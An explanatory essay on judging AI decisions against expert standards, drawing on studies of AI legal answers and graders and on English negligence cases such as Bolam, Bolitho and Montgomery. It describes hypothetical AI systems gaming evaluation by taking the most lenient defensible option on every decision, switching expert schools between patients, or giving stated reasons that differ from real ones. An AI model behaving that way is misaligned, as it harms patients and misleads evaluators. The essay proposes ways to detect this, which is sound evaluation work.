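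Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at about the same length as the professors. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose from each pair the answer they would rather give a student.

The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and the lowest rate for any one professor was 56%. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. "Harmful" meant likely to hinder a student's learning, not likely to lose money for a client who followed the answer.

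The professors varied widely around this average. Colleagues flagged 1% of one professor's answers and almost 40% of another's. By this measure, the AI was safer than the average professor but not safer than the best one, who also roughly tied with the AI systems in the head-to-head comparisons.

The professors had at most about three minutes to write each answer and were asked not to do any research. Their answers are a reasonable baseline for an AI that answers quick questions after class, but a poor one for the claim that AI understands contract law better than professors do, since a professor with an hour and a library might write a much better answer.

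Longer answers won more often, but Salinas and colleagues found that length and other features of the writing explained only part of the AI's lead. The professors also agreed with one another more than their general preference for AI would explain, and the researchers concluded that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, co-author Sarath Sanga says that the AI met "the latent professional standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments."

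The evidence that the professors share a standard is uneven. If each professor chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time and otherwise decided independently, any two would agree on about 64% of pairs, because 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64. Agreement was barely higher, at about 65%, for doctrine and invented facts. It was about 77% on policy questions, a much clearer sign of common criteria, even though lawyers can argue well for opposite conclusions on such questions.

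When professionals consistently prefer an AI's answers to questions with no single correct answer, this shows that the AI writes what the profession regards as good answers. That is useful evidence for a law school choosing a tutor, but it can't show that the profession's standard is sound. These 16 professors also may not represent the whole profession, because the team invited 60 and those who took part were more likely to teach at elite schools. Showing that students would learn more would require a trial with students.

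Researchers could test the professors' preferences on questions that have a correct answer, such as those about a particular case or statute. They could check every answer against the source, then count how often the professors chose a wrong answer over a right one. If this happened often, the professors' preferences on policy questions would deserve less trust too.

### When AI graders agree with each other

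Professors' time is expensive, so Salinas and colleagues used an AI model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare answers from more AI systems. The model agreed with the professors' majority choice about as often as the professor who agreed with it most. The AI grader in the LEXam study of Swiss law exams had also passed a check against human experts. A study of the European Court of Human Rights shows why such a check is necessary.

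The European Court of Human Rights decides whether European states have violated people's rights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases and asked it to predict whether the Court would find a violation and explain why. Three senior law students and three AI models then graded its explanations in 22 cases, using the Court's own reasoning as a reference.

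The AI graders agreed with each other much more than the students did. On how thoroughly the explanations covered each legal step, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41 for the AI graders and 0.09 for the students. But each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The AI graders may have agreed because they shared tendencies that have little to do with good legal reasoning.

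The warning is sound, but the students' scores are too noisy to show how bad the AI graders were. If a single student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three students has a reliability of about

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

Even a perfect grader's scores would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that average. The best AI grader, GPT-5.5, reached 0.33, roughly two-thirds of that limit. The students' alpha is also low partly because they used a narrow range of scores, mostly 4s and 5s. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time.

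The study also shows that predicting a ruling and reasoning well about it are separate skills. Always predicting that the Court would find a violation would have been right in 77% of the cases. GPT-5.4 matched that with two sets of instructions and got one more case right with a third. Its explanations were almost equally thorough when its prediction was right (4.27 out of 5) and when it was wrong (4.20). The facts came from the Court's published judgments, and about half of the cases could have been in the model's training data. Any leaked information about the rulings seems to have helped it very little, since it barely beat the simple rule.

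When the Court's reasoning is the reference, an explanation can lose marks for disagreeing with the Court even if a dissenting judge would have admired it. It can also lose marks because the model lacked information the Court had. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printed material sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis partly because the parties did not dispute it. GPT-5.4 did not have the parties' submissions, so it could not have known this.

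An evaluator can test graders without relying on the Court's view or the students' average by planting errors in sound legal explanations. The errors should be ones that no competent lawyer would defend, such as citing an overturned ruling as current law or leaving out a required step. A valid grader should give the damaged versions lower marks. If three AI graders give them the same high marks as the originals, their agreement is no evidence that they grade well.

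## When experts disagree about what a good decision is

When no later event can show whether a decision was right, evaluators often use the expert majority as the standard. The argument is that experts know best what a good decision is, the majority represents them, and an AI that disagrees with the majority is therefore at fault. This works fairly well for questions of fact, where each vote is evidence about what is true, but badly when experts agree on the facts and weigh them differently.

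### Testing the majority argument

Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe mental illness, causes convulsions. British psychiatrists in the 1950s disagreed about whether to give patients a relaxant drug first. e-lawresources' *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee [1957] 1 WLR 583* explains that the drug carried a very small risk of death, but without it there was a small risk that the convulsions would cause fractures.

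Suppose every psychiatrist agrees that, among 10,000 patients, the drug would kill one and prevent 20 serious fractures. The decision to use it then depends on whether one death is worse than 20 fractures. Psychiatrists know more than other people about the two numbers, but they aren't trained to weigh a death against a fracture. The first step of the argument therefore covers only part of the decision.

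If three psychiatrists out of five consider the death worse, the vote shows what most of that panel prefers. Condorcet's theorem adds no support here, because it assumes a correct answer exists. The third step also has the odd consequence that, in a profession split 55 to 45, nearly half the members would be at fault whenever they acted on their own considered view. Courts face the same problem when an injured patient sues, and English judges have long refused to settle it by counting experts.

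### A responsible minority

The leading English case arose from this therapy. John Bolam suffered a serious fracture during treatment without the relaxant drug, and sued the hospital. *A responsible body of medical men*, an article from the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, describes how much practice varied among the psychiatrists who gave evidence in 1957. Bolam's expert called it "foolhardy" not to hold the patient down and said he always warned patients of the dangers. The hospital called three doctors who disagreed. *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (Brooke, 2015) reports that one of them would not mention the risks unless asked, because he didn't want to give a mentally ill patient the chance to refuse the only helpful treatment.

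The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The hospital won. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a legal commentary, traces how English courts applied this test over the following decades. In *Maynard*, a later case, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, added that a judge cannot find negligence just by preferring one respectable body of opinion to another. A decision to operate that was reasonable at the time is also not negligent just because the operation later proved unnecessary. Likewise, an evaluator should not fault an AI for taking a reasonable risk just because it turned out badly.

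The House of Lords limited this deference in *Bolitho* (1997). A doctor had failed to come when a nurse reported that two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was struggling to breathe. He later suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage, and eventually died. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come, but the doctor said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had. The court therefore had to decide whether not inserting a tube would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted one, and three said that doing so would have been inappropriate.

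The three prevailed. The procedure meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which has risks, so their position was at least logical. But the Lords held that a court may reject a body of expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all". They gave the example of *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor withheld penicillin from a patient whose skin infection could lead to blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same, but the court still found negligence, because the danger was grave and there was no good reason to run the risk.

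*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that the trial judge in *Bolitho* would not have been acting as a doctor by siding with the five experts, since choosing between witnesses is a judge's ordinary job. This objection is good on questions of fact. The experts disagreed partly about whether the boy's symptoms pointed to failing lungs, and on such a question five informed opinions are better evidence than three. The objection is weaker where experts differ only in how much risk they would accept.

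Some US states have a similar defence, the "two schools of thought" doctrine. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that a considerable number of recognised and respected specialists support. The court set no minimum number, but its test is stricter than *Bolam* because the support of a few eminent doctors may not be enough.

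### What only the patient can decide

All of these tests leave the decision to doctors, unless their reasons are very poor. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped leaving it to doctors to decide which risks a patient needs to hear about. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was worried about giving birth to a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. They did get stuck, and the baby was injured. The obstetrician testified that Montgomery would no doubt have asked for a caesarean if told of the risk.

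The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. For example, a small risk of blindness in one eye matters more to someone who is already blind in the other. The judges reasoned that patients differ in how they weigh a longer life against a better one, or their appearance against relief from pain, and that doctors cannot form an objective medical view of these choices. They said that applying *Bolam* to disclosure would protect differences in practice that came only from doctors' differing views of how much respect they owed their patients.

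### Turning the legal tests into scoring rules

An evaluator can adapt each test to an AI. The last column shows what happens when the AI chooses an option that two out of ten experts support.

| Test | The AI's choice is acceptable if | Result with 2 of 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert majority | Most experts would make it | Fails |
| *Bolam* | A responsible group of experts supports it | Passes if the two speak for such a group |
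| Two schools of thought | A considerable number of respected specialists support it | Unclear |
| *Bolitho* | A responsible group supports it for reasons that survive scrutiny | Depends on the reasons |
| *Montgomery* | The patient chose it after hearing the material risks and reasonable alternatives | Depends on what the AI told the patient |

The minority-friendly rules need larger panels than majority voting does. If 10% of a profession holds a respectable view, a random panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody who holds it, in which case the evaluator will wrongly mark that view as a mistake. A panel needs 29 experts to have a 95% chance of including at least one who holds it.

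Larger panels create the opposite danger, because they are more likely to include someone who answers by mistake. If each of 20 experts independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving an indefensible answer, at least one will do so 64% of the time. Accepting every answer an expert gave would therefore excuse many of the AI's errors. A soft label has the same weakness, since it doesn't show whether experts would stand by their answers. The evaluator can show each minority answer, with its reasons, to the rest of the panel and ask whether a competent colleague could defend it.

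*Bolam* and similar tests were also designed to decide who should pay damages, so they set a minimum standard. Two AIs could both meet it in every case even though most patients would much prefer one of them.

### An AI that always takes the lenient view

Judging one decision at a time also leaves a loophole. Dr X, for example, might rarely warn patients about a drug's side effects because she phones each of them a week later, while Dr Y never phones because he tells each patient which symptoms to look out for. Both have many respectable colleagues who work the same way. An AI that takes the less demanding view on each decision can skip both the warning and the call, because one school accepts each omission.

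Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 react badly, and either a warning or a phone call would catch 8 of them. Each doctor uses one of these safeguards and catches 8, while the AI uses neither and catches none. Yet the AI passes the *Bolam* rule when each omission is judged separately, because one doctor would defend leaving out the warning and the other would defend leaving out the call, though neither would defend leaving out both.

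The gap grows with the number of questions. If 30% of experts take the lenient view on each of ten unrelated questions, only about six experts in a million will take it on all ten. An AI could take the lenient view every time without its developer intending it. Training that rewards an AI for saving staff time, and penalises it only for decisions that no expert would defend, would push it towards doing this.

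*Bolitho* offers a partial remedy. A court hearing one injured patient's case would see both omissions together and could reject the combination as illogical, even if it accepted each omission on its own. Evaluators can do the same by asking experts to judge a patient's whole care instead of isolated decisions.

Checking whether some respectable school supports each decision would not catch an AI that switches schools between patients. Suppose one school scans patients with mild chest pain and only monitors those with mild headaches, because it wants to spend a limited budget on heart problems. Another school does the reverse. If an AI scans neither group, each of its decisions matches a respectable school, so no single patient's record would reveal the problem. The evaluator would have to count how often the AI chose the less demanding option across all the cases where the experts split.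 If the most lenient expert on the panel chose it in 28 of 40 cases and the AI chose it in all 40, the AI's choices probably don't come from any one school.

### What a consistency requirement costs

The obvious response is to make the developer state in advance which standard the AI follows, then score the AI against it. This would close the loophole but has drawbacks.

Requiring an AI to be consistent would hold it to a stricter rule than people. Experts contradict themselves, as the pathologists who re-read difficult biopsies often did. A stricter rule for AI is still reasonable, since one system may make more decisions in a week than a doctor makes in a career. But consistency at that scale can also spread a mistake to every patient. If two schools each treat half of 100,000 patients and one school turns out to be wrong, 50,000 patients will have had the worse treatment. If an AI applies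 one school's view to everybody, either all 100,000 will have had the worse treatment or none will. The profession may also take longer to discover the mistake, because fewer patients will have had the other treatment for comparison.

A rigid requirement could also penalize an AI for responding to what patients want. Two patients with identical scans may have different wishes, which should count under *Montgomery*. An AI should therefore be free to change its approach for a reason it could openly give the patient. To check that it changes only for such reasons, an evaluator could present the same case twice and vary only something that neither school considers relevant, such as how busy the clinic is. It would be a fault for the AI to move to the more lenient school when the clinic is busy, even if both of its answers are respectable.

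Following the majority doesn't guarantee consistency either. Suppose a ward has two free beds and three patients, and each of three doctors would admit a different pair. Each patient gets two of the three votes, so following the majority on each patient would mean admitting all three to two beds. Like the lenient AI's decisions, the majority's can add up to a plan that none of the experts would defend.

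### Safety specialists and the wider public

For many decisions about what an AI should say or do, experts may not be the right reference population.

*A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) examined 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A trust and safety specialist had labelled each conversation safe or unsafe, and five more specialists had checked the label. Evaluators often call such labels "gold" and treat them as correct. The conversations also had ratings from 123 people in the United States, recruited in roughly equal numbers from 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity.

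The specialists and the majority of the raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the specialists said "unsafe" and the raters' majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Since the specialists called half of all the conversations unsafe, an AI that perfectly predicted the raters' majority would identify only 40% of the conversations the specialists considered unsafe. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people were so "scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The specialists called this unsafe because of bias, but 70 of 104 raters called it safe.

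Some of this gap exists because the specialists know more about policy. The two groups' judgments correlated least on whether a reply broke company policy (0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content). The specialists' job included writing safety guidelines, so they are the better authority on this question. They may also recognise a kind of harm that other people would notice only after it had spread. But someone can know what a policy forbids without knowing whether it forbids the right things. Judgments differed widely on insults, sexism and religion, where a specialist's training gives less reason to override everyone else.

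The raters' majority isn't a neutral alternative. Individual raters said "unsafe" 33% of the time, but the majority did so on only 24% of the conversations, so voting hid some of their concerns. The sample also had equal numbers from each group, which doesn't match the US population, let alone the users of a chatbot sold worldwide. Anyone who replaced the specialists with these raters would still have to explain why the raters' views should count instead.

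### Choosing the jury openly

Jury learning makes that choice explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed it for moderating online comments, using a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and the raters had described their own gender, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics. The method works as follows:

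1. Train a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment, based on its text, the rater's characteristics and the rater's past scores.
2. Choose the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, half of them conservative.
3. Randomly draw 100 juries that fit this description from the pool of raters.
4. Predict every juror's score for the new comment, and average the scores within each jury.
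5. Use the median jury's average as the verdict. A score of 1 or more means "toxic".

Suppose half the jurors would rate a comment 0 and the other half would rate it 1.5. Their average is 0.75, so the comment stays up. If the moderator gives eight of the twelve seats to people who would rate it 1.5, the average rises to 1 and the comment counts as toxic. The method can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the result depended on who was on the jury.

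Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset did, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier trained on combined ratings. Pairs of raters disagreed more often about the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

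The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of changing the jury, because the model changed too. Gordon and colleagues found that their jury model predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard classifier even when the raters were the same (an average error of 0.27 points against 0.41), so some verdicts may have changed only because the new model was better. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of people would separate the two effects.

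The jurors are also only predictions of people, and they never discuss a case or change their minds. The model's predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points, which matters when the cutoff is 1. The method also doesn't determine who belongs on the jury. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and they recommend publishing the jury's make-up. Fixing the make-up before seeing any verdicts would also help, because a company that picks a jury after seeing the comment could always find a lenient one, just as it could choose the most lenient school of doctors.

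### What experts should still decide

Doubts about expert values can go too far. Most patients don't know which treatments exist, how often they work or what happens when they fail, and a vote among laypeople would not supply that knowledge. Experts have also seen how people live with the results. A surgeon who has looked after many patients with a permanent disability may know better what it is like than someone imagining it for the first time.

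The UK Supreme Court relied on professional judgment when it limited *Montgomery* eight years later. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who later died of a cardiac arrest. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of opinion agreed with the cardiologist that they were unsuitable, because the patient was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis. The court held that the *Bolam* test applies to deciding which treatments are reasonable alternatives. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which a doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six, the doctor need only discuss the four.

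The judges feared that a broader duty would bombard patients with information and force doctors to describe treatments they thought unsuitable. These are good reasons, and they also apply to an AI, which could easily list fifty options. But the family's lawyers argued, with some justification, that calling a treatment unsuitable involves a value judgment, with which the patient may disagree. A doctor might drop one treatment because it doesn't work and another because its side effects don't seem worth an extra year of life, and *Montgomery* gave the second kind of choice to patients.

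The doctor in Bolam's trial who kept quiet about the risks also relied on both kinds of judgment. He could learn from experience how many patients would refuse treatment after a warning, but not whether he was entitled to withhold the warning to stop them refusing.

With an AI, evaluators can separate the two more easily than a court can. They can have the AI list every option it considered and why it dropped each one. Experts can then check its claims about which treatments work and how often they cause harm. Where the AI dropped an option because the benefit seemed too small, patients should judge whether they would have wanted to hear about it. The AI's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so evaluators should also change a drug's effectiveness or side effects in the case and see whether the list changes as those reasons imply.

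### When the AI becomes the standard for doctors

Lawsuits could make the human standard depend on the AI, though all of these methods assume that the two are independent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented malpractice cases. A radiologist missed bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when an AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case. In both cases, they did so more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

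Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, which is a sensible reaction. If an AI finds 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans, and 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it will flag 9 scans with bleeds and 99 healthy ones. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would be right about 92% of them. But only the patients whose flagged bleeds were dismissed would sue, and the AI was right in all of their cases.

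Physicians as well as laypeople give weight to an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked US adults, German adults and German physicians to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose after a patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject an AI's recommendation of standard care than to accept it.

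That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice, because a doctor who rejects a standard dose also departs from standard care. A more revealing comparison is between doctors who all gave the nonstandard dose. On a scale from 1 to 7, German physicians rated the reasonableness of this treatment at about 6.1 on average when the AI had recommended it and 5.3 when the AI had recommended the standard dose. The US adults' ratings were 5.2 and 4.7, while the German adults' hardly differed. For two of the three groups, the AI's support made the same treatment look more reasonable, much as the support of a responsible body of doctors would.

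Some lawmakers may judge AI by the conduct of doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, that would let states license companies to provide medical care through AI. A company would get a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

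Together, these two standards would be circular. If doctors started following the AI for fear of being sued, the AI would match prudent doctors more closely without making better decisions. The minority views that *Bolam* protects could also disappear. A practice has the support of a responsible body of doctors only while enough doctors are willing to defend it, and few may do so if an AI's disagreement makes them likely to lose in court.

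Better working methods could relieve some of the pressure. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could lower doctors' risk of losing a malpractice suit, if they can find the time. Having doctors record their opinion before they consult the AI would help too, but those records would have to be protected from use in court. Otherwise, a doctor who expects the AI to disagree has a reason to write down the AI's likely answer instead.
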